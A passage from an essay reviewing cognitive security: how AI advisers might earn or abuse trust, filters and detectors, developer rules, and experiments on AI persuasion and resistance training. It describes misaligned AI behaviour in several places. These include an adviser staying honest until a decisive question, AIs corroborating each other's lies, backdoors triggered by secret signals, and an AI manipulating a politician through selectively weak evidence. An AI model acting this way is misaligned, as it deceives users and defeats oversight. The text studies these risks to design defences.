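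The same dispute arose over *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (jsteinhardt, 2026), which defines cognitive security as people's ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions. The post calls for independent tests of how AI systems affect users, combining simulated users with large studies of real ones. One reader objected that a good simulation of how AI affects people is also a good tool for working out how to affect them. jsteinhardt agreed that this was a real drawback, but argued that a large company gains little from simulating short-term effects because it can already experiment on its users, while outside evaluators gain more because they have few users or none.

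The word "security" also implies that the harm comes from a malicious opponent. The Cognitive Security Task Force, a group based at Stanford, explains in *Rethinking Cognitive Security* that it considered other framings, such as cognitive liberty and mental privacy, and chose security because it best fits a world in which people can build technologies to influence minds for malicious ends. A malicious opponent looks for whatever the defenders have not tested, so a training course or a detector could do well in trials against known methods and still fail against someone who has studied it.

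### Questions without an answer key

Davidson's persuader learns from statements that people have already sorted into true and false. Wei Dai asks in the comments whether the method works for philosophy, where no such set of statements exists and people don't agree on which arguments are good and which manipulative. Some forms of deception might work only on philosophical questions, so practice on other subjects would never reveal them.

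Lukas Finnveden replied that the proposal looks good to him from this point of view, because the alternatives are worse. On questions whose answers nobody can check, he expects developers to teach AIs to imitate human reasoning or to produce arguments that people like. One of the few ways to do better is to find habits of reasoning that work on checkable questions, such as noticing how an argument can mislead, and apply them to the others. Wei Dai thought this might help, but he also thought philosophical reasoning might involve a kind of thinking that checkable questions never require.

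This matters for loyalty as well as for philosophy. A persuader can practise on a claim like "The bank's phone number has changed", and a detector can learn from the result, because the claim is either true or false. There is no such answer to check "You owe this chatbot something after all it has done for you" against. A detector might still catch any lies the chatbot told to lead the user to that conclusion. But if every statement was true, and the user came to feel indebted over months of real help, it is unclear what the developers should train the detector to flag.

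### A trusted adviser

A detector can warn people that someone may be using a trick, but they often need to know whether a claim is true or what to do about it. Owain Evans and colleagues proposed in *Truthful AI* (2021) that society hold AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", false statements that a system could reasonably have been expected to avoid. Institutions would test systems before and after release, and would not have to prove that a system intended to lie.

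In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman described what such advisers could do for governments. His main example is COVID-19, where local officials in Wuhan may have had career reasons to play down the first cases. An official with a trusted AI adviser could have asked what would serve the country as a whole, followed the advice, and pointed to it if anyone blamed him later. Shulman thinks politicians would benefit in the same way when spending heavily on vaccines that might not work.

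So an adviser is valuable partly because it protects people from blame when they follow its advice. The same could be true in an office. A help-desk worker may suspect that the angry executive on the phone is an impostor, but worry about her job if she is wrong. If the company's own system has flagged the call, she can refuse without defending her own judgement.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because nearly all powerful people would hate the result but many underestimate the danger. He writes that his estimate of the probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to have reasonable beliefs about that danger. This is one person's estimate, and it assumes that people who understood the danger would act on it.

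Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI automates research, anyone willing to devote enough compute will be able to quickly build strong tools for finding out what is true. Compute that one system is using isn't available to another, so aligned systems that held most of it could indirectly protect human judgement by building more of these tools than a misaligned rival could. But Shulman notes that cheap machine labour also makes propaganda cheaper. Few scientists will argue that the Earth is 6,000 years old, but AI could produce as many polished arguments for it as anyone would pay for.

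### How an adviser would earn trust

Finnveden and Shulman both want people to have reasons for trusting an adviser. The obvious place to start is the adviser's record on questions with known answers. If it has answered n of these without a mistake, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. After 3,000 correct answers, it probably makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000.

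That calculation holds only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. A misaligned adviser could answer 3,000 questions honestly because it was waiting for one that mattered. The record is also weak evidence about questions whose answers arrive too late. According to Forethought's essay, developers will have no known outcomes to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead. Finnveden would use forecasts of one to twelve months to learn which kinds of reasoning work, then apply that reasoning to longer forecasts.

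He also proposes that researchers build advisers to mislead people as subtly as possible, then test whether those people notice. If they believe terrible forecasts, everyone should assume that a scheming AI could do the same to them. This resembles Davidson's exercise, but it tests the person and adviser together instead of collecting individual methods.

Independent evaluators could examine AI advisers that are already in use. Finnveden suggests that they publish how many of an adviser's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and whether it tells different audiences contradictory things. They could also check whether it becomes evasive on topics where its maker has money at stake. In the most direct test, people would talk with the adviser about a subject and then answer questions on it. If they systematically do worse than people who hadn't talked with it, the adviser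 may be misleading them, even if everything it said was true.

People could also check an AI's advice against advice from rival AIs. Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI and is told that the best rules are those most favourable to OpenAI. Nobody should rely on that answer alone. But if computer scientists on the left and on the right each trained their own system to predict events accurately, and both systems gave the same answer, people would have more reason to trust it. He compares this to geology, where scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived even though their religions have incompatible creation stories. An outsider can learn something from that agreement even if he can't follow the evidence.

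Agreement between AI systems is convincing only if they could have disagreed. Models from two companies may make the same mistakes if they were trained on much the same text, and two misaligned models might support each other's lies. When systems do disagree, this helps only if someone can settle the question. Two AI advisers might agree on everything that people can check this year and differ only about what a policy will have done in five years. One could then ask both what they expect to see after six months, after a year and so on, until their predictions diverge. This works if the consequences appear gradually, but not if the first visible difference is the disaster that one of them predicted.

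### Who chooses the adviser

Whoever decides which AI adviser is trustworthy faces the same problem the adviser was supposed to solve. A person with good judgement can examine track records and audits and choose well, but someone who believes whatever sounds confident will probably choose an adviser that sounds confident. Forethought's essay describes this as a feedback loop. People often prefer the truth when the choice is clear, but if their judgement starts out poor enough, they can't tell which methods lead to it.

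People may also not want an honest adviser. Many choose news that flatters their side, although Shulman observes that hardly anyone would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them. People might also ask an AI to help them keep their faith or their political principles. The AI would then shape what they read and whom they talked to, and might lead them to stop thinking about how they had set it up. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's understanding of the world. He worries more about governments that would choose such an AI for everyone.

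If individuals choose their AI advisers badly, a government or company could choose for them, but then whoever controls the adviser has great influence over everyone who uses it. Finnveden and Shulman would divide the choice among institutions with different political loyalties. Each could train its own adviser or inspect a shared one, and citizens would listen to whichever institution they already trusted. Shulman thinks this could work well once the technology is mature and widely understood, but would be much harder in the early years, when one company or country is far ahead. Its rivals could not build an equivalent adviser, and the leader would be reluctant to hand over its own for inspection.

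Finnveden's essay gives a reason to start early. People may support a new method of finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm their beliefs, but once it contradicts them, they have a motive to reject it. A parliament that agreed today on how to test AI advisers might therefore accept verdicts in five years that it would have rejected from a system introduced that week. This kind of pre-emption might work for trust, because people commit to a procedure for testing advisers rather than to a particular AI.

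### Impostors and successors

People usually trust a name, a voice or an icon, and someone else can take over any of these. Suppose a widower has relied on the same assistant for three years and it has never misled him about money. If he then receives a request in its usual style to move his savings, those three years make him more likely to trust it, whoever sent it. He might have been more careful if he had never had a good adviser.

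To guard against impostors, an assistant could sign its messages cryptographically, as banking websites already do, and the widower's phone could refuse anything without a valid signature. But a signature shows only where a message came from. If the company replaces the model behind the assistant, the new model can also sign messages, and it inherits the old model's reputation. Evaluators would have to test each new model before users relied on it, and companies update their models often.

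The model may also contain a backdoor. Shulman describes how someone could train an AI to behave normally until it receives a secret signal, and then to serve someone else. A government contractor could hide such a backdoor in a system that it sells to the army. Inspectors could not be sure of finding it, just as Russia or China could not be certain of finding every flaw in a copy of Windows. Shulman wants governments to fund research on this problem. One possibility he mentions is to put decisions to a majority vote among several systems, which would limit the damage a single corrupted system could do, even if nobody knew which one it was.

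### The cost of doubting good advice

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, argues that people are wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman they could resist by being stubborn. In the essay's main example, a busy politician's most capable adviser is an AI. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells her that her longtime human adviser is secretly working against her. Her chief of staff and a think-tank report seem to confirm this, but both relied on AI. When she asks for evidence against the claim, the AI gives her the weakest it can find.

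The politician has no special reason to doubt this report, since many of the AI's surprising claims have turned out to be true. According to the essay, the AI's usefulness discourages checking, because anyone who verifies everything will work more slowly and may lose to a rival who doesn't.

A small calculation shows how reasonable it can be to stop checking. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is deceptive, L the loss if someone follows a deceptive one, and c the cost of a check that would certainly expose it. Checking pays only if

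p × L > c.

If a manager thinks her adviser deceives her once in 10,000 recommendations, and a typical deception would cost her $100,000, checking a recommendation is worth $10 to her. Spending an hour on each one would waste her time. As the adviser improves, the probability of deception falls and checking becomes harder to justify.

The formula also suggests that the manager should verify only the few largest decisions, since the same check is worth $5,000 if $50 million is at stake. But she has to know which decisions are large, and a misaligned adviser could present an important choice as routine or get what it wants through many small ones. Her figure of one in 10,000 also comes from the cases she has looked into, which may not be the ones where the adviser would deceive her. A fixed rule that somebody else must confirm any payment above a certain size would avoid both problems, because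 the adviser would not decide when it applies.

The essay pessimistically assumes that developers have failed to control their AIs' goals, that different AIs may cooperate, and that nobody has prepared defences. Even then, it predicts that AI would get most people to do something slightly crazy, but not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. Its suggested defences include having rival AIs expose each other's lies and preventing copies of one AI from sharing a large memory across a government. These would make the sources more independent for the politician in the example, who believes that several sources agree when she is hearing from one source several times.

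### Filters on what people hear

An adviser could also filter messages by examining each one before the user reads it. In a 2021 story about how AI might go wrong, Christiano described a world where automated systems look at most messages first and tell the reader what effect the sender intends, so that he can decide whether to read them. Wei Dai asked how this could work against someone who tells his AI to befriend Christiano over several years and gradually lead him towards some ideology. Each message would look like part of an ordinary conversation about right and wrong.

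Wei Dai considered how a filter might detect messages from people whom an AI had manipulated. It might learn what each person would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign of manipulation. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Wei Dai reached a surprising conclusion and wanted to discuss it with Christiano, his own AI might warn him that Christiano's filter would flag the message and that he could be blocked. He might then decide not to send it. The ideas that spread would be those the filters had predicted, and human moral progress would depend on how well the filters were designed.

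Such a mistake would also be hard to correct, because the existing filters would treat a proposal for a better filter as an attempt to get past them.

Christiano said he had a different kind of filter in mind, one that would assess a message's effect on the reader rather than whether the sender is malicious. He thinks that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so a defender with an equally capable AI should be able to keep up. The filter would not need to block many messages, because it could deliver one that is likely to cause a mistaken belief along with an explanation of the mistake. He also suggested that people could postpone their deepest moral arguments until the dangerous period was over.

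Explaining is much safer than blocking, because the reader still sees the message and can disagree with the filter. But for questions of value, it doesn't resolve the difficulty Wei Dai raised, because the filter can't explain a mistake that neither it nor anyone else knows how to recognise. Christiano was more worried that people would keep having those arguments online, unprotected, instead of postponing them, which seems plausible. A filter can also keep up with the attacker only if it is about as capable, and someone using last year's free model could not count on that.

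### When the truth has an advantage

Defenders have one advantage over a deceiver, which is that their claims are true. Davidson calls a method of persuasion "asymmetric" if it works much better for true claims than for false ones. A worked proof is an example, since a false claim has no valid proof. In his repeated contest between persuader and detector, he expects the persuader to use such methods when arguing for a true claim, because the detector will learn to recognise them as signs of honesty. To argue for a false claim, the persuader has to imitate them convincingly.

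Shulman would build on this by making the rules of argument stricter. An AI adviser might have to cite sources that exist or commit to a method before it sees the data. Researchers would then train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and tighten the rules until it failed. Ideally, the final rules would stop a dishonest AI from making its case without stopping an honest one.

He sees a modest version of this in journalism. Even unreliable newspapers seldom invent a source outright, because rivals can check. They mislead readers by combining true statements to suggest something false. Truth has a large advantage over invented sources but a much smaller one over misleading selections of facts. AI might extend that advantage if it could cheaply measure which false beliefs readers take from an article.

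So the truth's advantage depends on whether someone can check the claim without too much effort or expense, and on whether the result reaches the person who needs it. The 2026 essay argues that it may not, because an AI that summarises someone's news can leave the correction out. A false story usually conflicts with other facts eventually, which helps a historian and may help a voter, but comes too late for a clerk who has to decide during a phone call. If the caller claims to be the finance director, though, one call to the director's usual number gives the truth a decisive advantage within a minute, even if the clerk is no better at judging arguments.

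Truth gives no advantage at all when an attacker says nothing false, as with an honest bribe or an appeal to loyalty.

### Developers' written rules

Developers have begun to write down how their models may influence people. Shulman describes how Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language, such as choosing the less power-seeking of two responses, and has an AI judge which response follows them better. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids them to manipulate people, which includes exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing someone's reason. They may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid an assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or selective emphasis.

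These rules still allow an aligned AI to warn and teach its user. If it sees signs that another system is trying to win him over, it can show him the suspicious messages and offer to look at future ones. But it can't exaggerate the danger to make sure he listens.

Warnings that nobody asked for are a harder case. If an assistant that millions of people use for recipes and homework starts telling all of them to distrust a competing product, they can't easily tell whether it is protecting them or promoting its maker. A school or an employer could settle this openly by asking for such warnings and deciding what they should cover. People would then decide whether to warn users in advance, which is slower but leaves someone accountable if the warnings are wrong.

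Davidson's persuader would break both companies' rules by design, so a developer would have to build it as a separate model and keep it confined. A model may also fail to follow the rules its company has written for it. Finnveden lists publishing such rules as one way to be open about how AIs decide what to communicate. Publication also lets outsiders test whether a model follows the rules. If a company has promised that its assistant will not steer people, an evaluator can give the assistant a reason to steer them and see whether it does.

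## Experiments on how far AI can change beliefs and behaviour

How much protection people need depends on how easily AI can change their minds and on what they do afterwards. Psychologists and political scientists disagreed about how gullible people are long before chatbots existed, and knowing about that disagreement helps make sense of the AI experiments.

### How gullible people are to begin with

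In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim that humans evolved epistemic vigilance, a defence against other people's mistakes and lies. They reason that humans depend heavily on what others tell them, and that listening would stop being worthwhile without such a defence.

Hugo Mercier, a member of that group, applied the idea to mass persuasion in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that propagandists and advertisers mostly fail to change minds, and that people more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. Research on elections gives him some support. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaign outreach, such as mail and door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate of its average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

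Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, by contrast, holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. In laboratory tests, people typically distinguish lies from truths only slightly better than chance. In *The evolution of testimony*, Michaelian uses research on lie detection to argue, against Sperber and colleagues, that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and much less because listeners are vigilant. If he is right, people have largely relied on other speakers' honesty to protect them from deception, and would lose much of that protection when talking with a dishonest AI.

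Both sides may be right about different messages. Voters can compare an advertisement with their existing opinion of the candidates, but a help-desk worker has no existing opinion about whether a caller has forgotten his password, and people often forget passwords. People who guard against deception by checking whether a claim is plausible would reject many big lies but believe a caller who lies about forgetting his password.

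Whole groups can also lose their vigilance. The Cognition and Culture blog post *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a circle of believers who don't welcome dissenters and who made it hard for even a neutral observer to interview them. People in such groups seem to have given up their usual caution for what the post calls epistemic recklessness.

### What makes a model persuasive

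*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes on average with a model that the researchers had told which side to argue, and then rated the statement again. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation.

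Talking to a model was more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies. The benefit of conversation may therefore depend on how researchers set it up.

The main purpose of the British experiments was to find out what would make future models more persuasive. The researchers varied the model's size, instructions, knowledge of the user and post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

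| Change to the model | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
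| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The reward model was a second AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

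That result counts against trying to keep persuasive AI from a misaligned rival by occupying compute. The smallest models in these experiments can run on a laptop, so a misaligned system would still have enough compute to talk to people even if aligned systems held nearly all the world's processors.

Personalisation achieved surprisingly little. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that many people fear it because profiling individuals and writing a message for each one used to take a lot of labour, and language models may remove that limit. But no method of personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues tried in 2025 added more than one point. The models had information such as the participant's age, party and reasons for holding an opinion. A chatbot that someone has confided in for two years has much more, and these experiments did not test what it could do with that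 information.

The researchers also estimated that a model using the best combination of all these methods would have an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates in the American or Polish presidential election or the Canadian federal election. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. Talking for about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The shift is small, but Lin and colleagues note that the effects were larger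 than researchers usually observe from video advertisements.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In a press release, Nature Asia (2025) gives this as a reason to doubt that the results would carry over to a real campaign. It is also mildly discouraging for defenders, because the AI swayed people despite the warning.

### True and false claims work equally well

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values were less effective, and some performed worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

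The newer GPT-4o was less accurate when it was told to use information. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 62% of its claims as accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model that uses many facts to persuade people may run out of true ones.

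But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the other side had lied or made things up. So if some forms of argument favour the truth, as Davidson hopes, they need more time, or more help with checking claims, than a short conversation provides.

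When many true facts support its position, an aligned AI could argue about as persuasively as a dishonest rival without lying. But it would still have to reach the listener, and being right would give it no special advantage.

Distrust doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes true messages less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus among academic economists, without deceiving anyone. It was less persuasive when people believed it had a political bias, so their distrust made them more likely to keep their misconceptions.

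### AI against professional persuaders

A misaligned AI would add little to the existing danger if human con artists and canvassers could already persuade people as well as it could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared human and AI persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants discussed UK policies with either a human or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The best performers could win £1,000, and the debaters had about eight paid hours to research the issues.

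AI beat the ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. The researchers then spent about eight hours coaching 43 of the debaters. These debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said in their place. After the coaching, AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI produced almost 300 words nearly instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. This suggests that a messaging service could crudely limit AI persuasion by capping how fast an unverified account writes, which would barely inconvenience honest users. But a capped AI would still be as persuasive as a very good human persuader, and it could run thousands of these slower conversations at once.

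The canvassers' results also help explain why these effects are so much larger than those of election campaigns. In the text experiment, canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, whereas Kalla and Broockman put the average effect of campaign contact at about zero. The experiment concerned policies rather than candidates, which accounts for some of the difference. But the participants had also agreed to talk for about 15 minutes, and few people give a canvasser that much time. Part of every effect in these studies, whether the persuader was human or AI, probably comes from paying participants for their attention.

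### How long the effects last

AI's effect on attitudes partly fades over time. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect they measured remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

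This fading is a serious difficulty for an aligned AI trying to reach people first. Even if it persuaded a whole population of something true and useful in January, most of the effect of one conversation could be gone by autumn, so it would have to keep talking to them. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the change last, and the answer will apply to a misaligned AI as well.

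None of this fading hinders an attacker like the help-desk caller, who needs only a single act.

### From opinions to actions

Only a few experiments measured what people did. The strongest result comes from another part of the contest between AI and professional canvassers. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give to the charity, in conversations lasting a median of ten minutes. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had talked about something neutral, those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked with the AI gave about 21p more.

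About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again. They could no longer detect an effect on giving from either the AI or the canvassers.

In the British petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, including emotional appeals, planning the act in detail and asking for small commitments first. The weakest raised signing by 16.2 points and the strongest, which combined the others, by 23.7. Because the choice of strategy mattered fairly little, they suggest that a persuader's main obstacle may be getting people to talk at all. If so, blocking unsolicited messages from strangers' chatbots might protect people more than teaching them to recognise each technique, though it would not protect them from a chatbot they had chosen themselves.

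Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with a larger sum in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could have been due to chance.

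The most likely explanation is that nobody had told the AI to persuade anyone. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation with people who wanted to keep some of the money, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The study, which had 572 people including the advisers, could also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

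Two findings matter for defenders. Whether an adviser had influenced people could not be judged from how convincing they rated it. Participants who felt that their adviser agreed with them tended to find it less manipulative. This second finding is only a correlation, but an AI trying to manipulate someone would have good reason to start by agreeing with them.

Google DeepMind's study of manipulation falls between these results. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model argued for a policy, an investment or a food supplement, and a comparison group read cards arguing for the same side. The study measured two behaviours for each topic, six in all. Compared with the cards, the AI produced a significant increase in two of them. More people were willing to sign a petition that matched their final opinion, and more staked a small bonus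 on their investment strategy.

| Experiment | What participants could do | What it could cost them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Sign a real petition | Some time, and their name and email address | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signed |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Donate from a bonus | Up to £1 | AI added 21p, canvassers 7p |
| Maier and colleagues | Promise part of a lottery prize | Up to £97, if they won | No detectable change |
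| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | Stake a bonus on an investment strategy | Up to £1 in the UK | More people invested |
| Akbulut and colleagues, public policy | Donate a bonus to a non-profit | Up to £3 in the UK | No significant change |

The DeepMind study also tested whether manipulative cues made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told the model to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. In most comparisons, the model was no better at changing beliefs or behaviour when told to use manipulative cues. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less. A detector that counts manipulative cues, as Davidson's might, could therefore miss an effective persuader while flagging an ineffective one.

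### Why a few points don't show that someone would betray an employer

The size of a shift in someone's opinion can't be used to estimate how likely they are to carry out a harmful request. Suppose a payroll clerk moves from 55 to 65 on a scale of support for rent control. She may never have to act on that opinion, and nobody will hold the change against her. If someone then asks her to send him the staff's bank details, she has to consider the risk to her job, the harm to her colleagues and possibly the police. The petition experiments found hardly any relation between changing attitudes and producing signatures, even though signing a petition is much closer to holding an opinion than stealing data is.

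However, an attacker could avoid asking for a betrayal by claiming to work for the payroll software company and to need the file to fix an error. The models in these experiments usually had one short conversation on an openly stated topic. They couldn't pay people, threaten them or pretend to be their boss. So the results are not an upper limit on what a misaligned AI could do, even though the participants were unusually attentive.

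A small average shift in willingness can also cause a large proportional change in how many people do something rare. Suppose willingness to leak a file follows a bell curve, and only people at least three standard deviations above the average would do it, which is about 13 in 10,000. (The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another.) If a conversation made everyone a third of a standard deviation more willing, the number would rise to about 38, nearly three times as many. This assumes that persuasion moves reluctant people as much as anyone else. If they refuse to listen once the request becomes serious, the number could stay at 13.

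### Averages and the most susceptible person

An average gain of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest didn't move. The difference might not matter to a political campaign, but it would matter to an attacker looking for the person who is easiest to persuade.

Researchers can look for differences between groups. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, AI's advantage over humans was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. Akbulut and colleagues found that results from India often differed from those in the UK and the US, so the average for one country may be a poor guide to another. But the result for a subgroup such as "people over 50" is still an average over hundreds of people.

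Finding the most susceptible individual is much harder. Someone who gives 60p after talking to an AI might have given 60p anyway, and researchers can't observe what that person would have given without the conversation. They could test one person many times, but the person would learn from each attempt.

Very susceptible people may also be missing from the samples. If one person in 10,000 would hand over a company's secrets after a ten-minute chat, a random group of 6,923 people would have only about a 50% chance of including at least one. The largest study, with 76,977 people, would include about eight, but the researchers wouldn't have noticed them because they asked only for participants' opinions. The samples also weren't random. Participants had signed up for online surveys and passed a check on their writing or attention, which someone in the middle of a breakdown is less likely to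 do.

### What no ethical experiment can test

Researchers can't cause real harm just to measure it, so Akbulut and colleagues used small apparent losses, such as part of a bonus, and told the participants the truth afterwards. They hope that low-level harm to individuals can indicate a risk of larger harm to society. That is reasonable for something like public opinion, where small changes add up, but small losses are a weaker guide to whether one engineer would copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) for a stranger.

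Part of that question can still be tested by experiment. An employer can send its staff a fake request for a password, and a worker who complies has made a real mistake that does the company no harm. The test works because the act is brief and its consequences are easy to remove. Researchers could not ethically isolate a lonely man for a year to see whether he would side with his chatbot against his family. Nor could they blackmail a civil servant, or convince a nurse that she had to harm a patient. Asking for consent first would protect the volunteers, but it would also tell them what was coming.

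The same limit makes the EU's AI Act harder to apply. The Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Before releasing a model, a developer can measure how often the model uses such techniques and small changes in belief and behaviour, but it has to infer any significant harm.

### How developers treat the capability

Two leading developers have dealt with this uncertainty differently. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets the capability levels at which a model needs additional safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The company said the addition put its earlier research on manipulation into practice. In November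 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, and in March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published the methods behind that evaluation.

OpenAI, by contrast, took persuasion off its list of tracked risks in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, which has a similar purpose, had originally tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. The revised framework tracks only risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm is measurable, severe and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

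OpenAI's decision has some merit if the danger is a gradual change in public opinion, because the effects fade and opponents can reply. It is less suited to the help-desk case, where a worker can hand over a password in a minute and the company may not be able to undo the damage. Rules about campaigning also would not restrain a misaligned model, because they apply to customers.

DeepMind's approach at least produces measurements, but they depend on what the researchers compare the model with. The model's results were weakest on health, where the comparison group's cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. A model can therefore look safer because the cards it is compared with are more persuasive, so a threshold based on such comparisons needs a fixed standard for the cards as well as for the model.

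## Trials of training people to resist manipulation

The most direct way to help people resist manipulation is to train them beforehand. Psychologists have run trials of such training since the early 1960s. Many employers now train their staff with phishing exercises, sending them fake versions of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords.

### Refuting an argument in advance

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) studied beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone has had to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He compared someone who holds such a belief to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who has no resistance to infection, and suggested that a small dose of the opposing argument might work like a vaccine.

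Inoculation has two parts. The first is threat, in which people learn that one of their beliefs is open to attack. The second is refutation, in which they read a weakened argument against the belief and an explanation of what is wrong with it. The refutation makes that one argument less convincing. McGuire expected resistance to carry over to new arguments as well, because the threat gives people a reason to look for support for their belief, and what they find could help them against attacks they have never seen.

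He tested 168 students at the University of Illinois, who read essays on four health beliefs and then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. Average agreement was 12.44 when a belief was not attacked and 9.94 after a strong essay against it. The table gives the averages for students who read a defence before the attack.

| Defence | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
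|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutations only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutations alone gave almost complete protection against the arguments they covered and none against new ones. Adding reasons in favour of the belief gave fairly good protection against both. In two earlier studies, where the attack came two days or a week later, refutations alone had worked against new arguments. McGuire suggested that people need some time to think of their own reasons, and that their motivation to do so eventually fades. For a help desk, this would mean explaining why a rule exists as well as listing known tricks, since a caller may have a new story.

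The defence worked about as well for students who read it after the attack as for those who read it before, at least within a single two-hour session. That is encouraging when an attack changes people's beliefs, which can be corrected later, but not when a worker has already given away a password.

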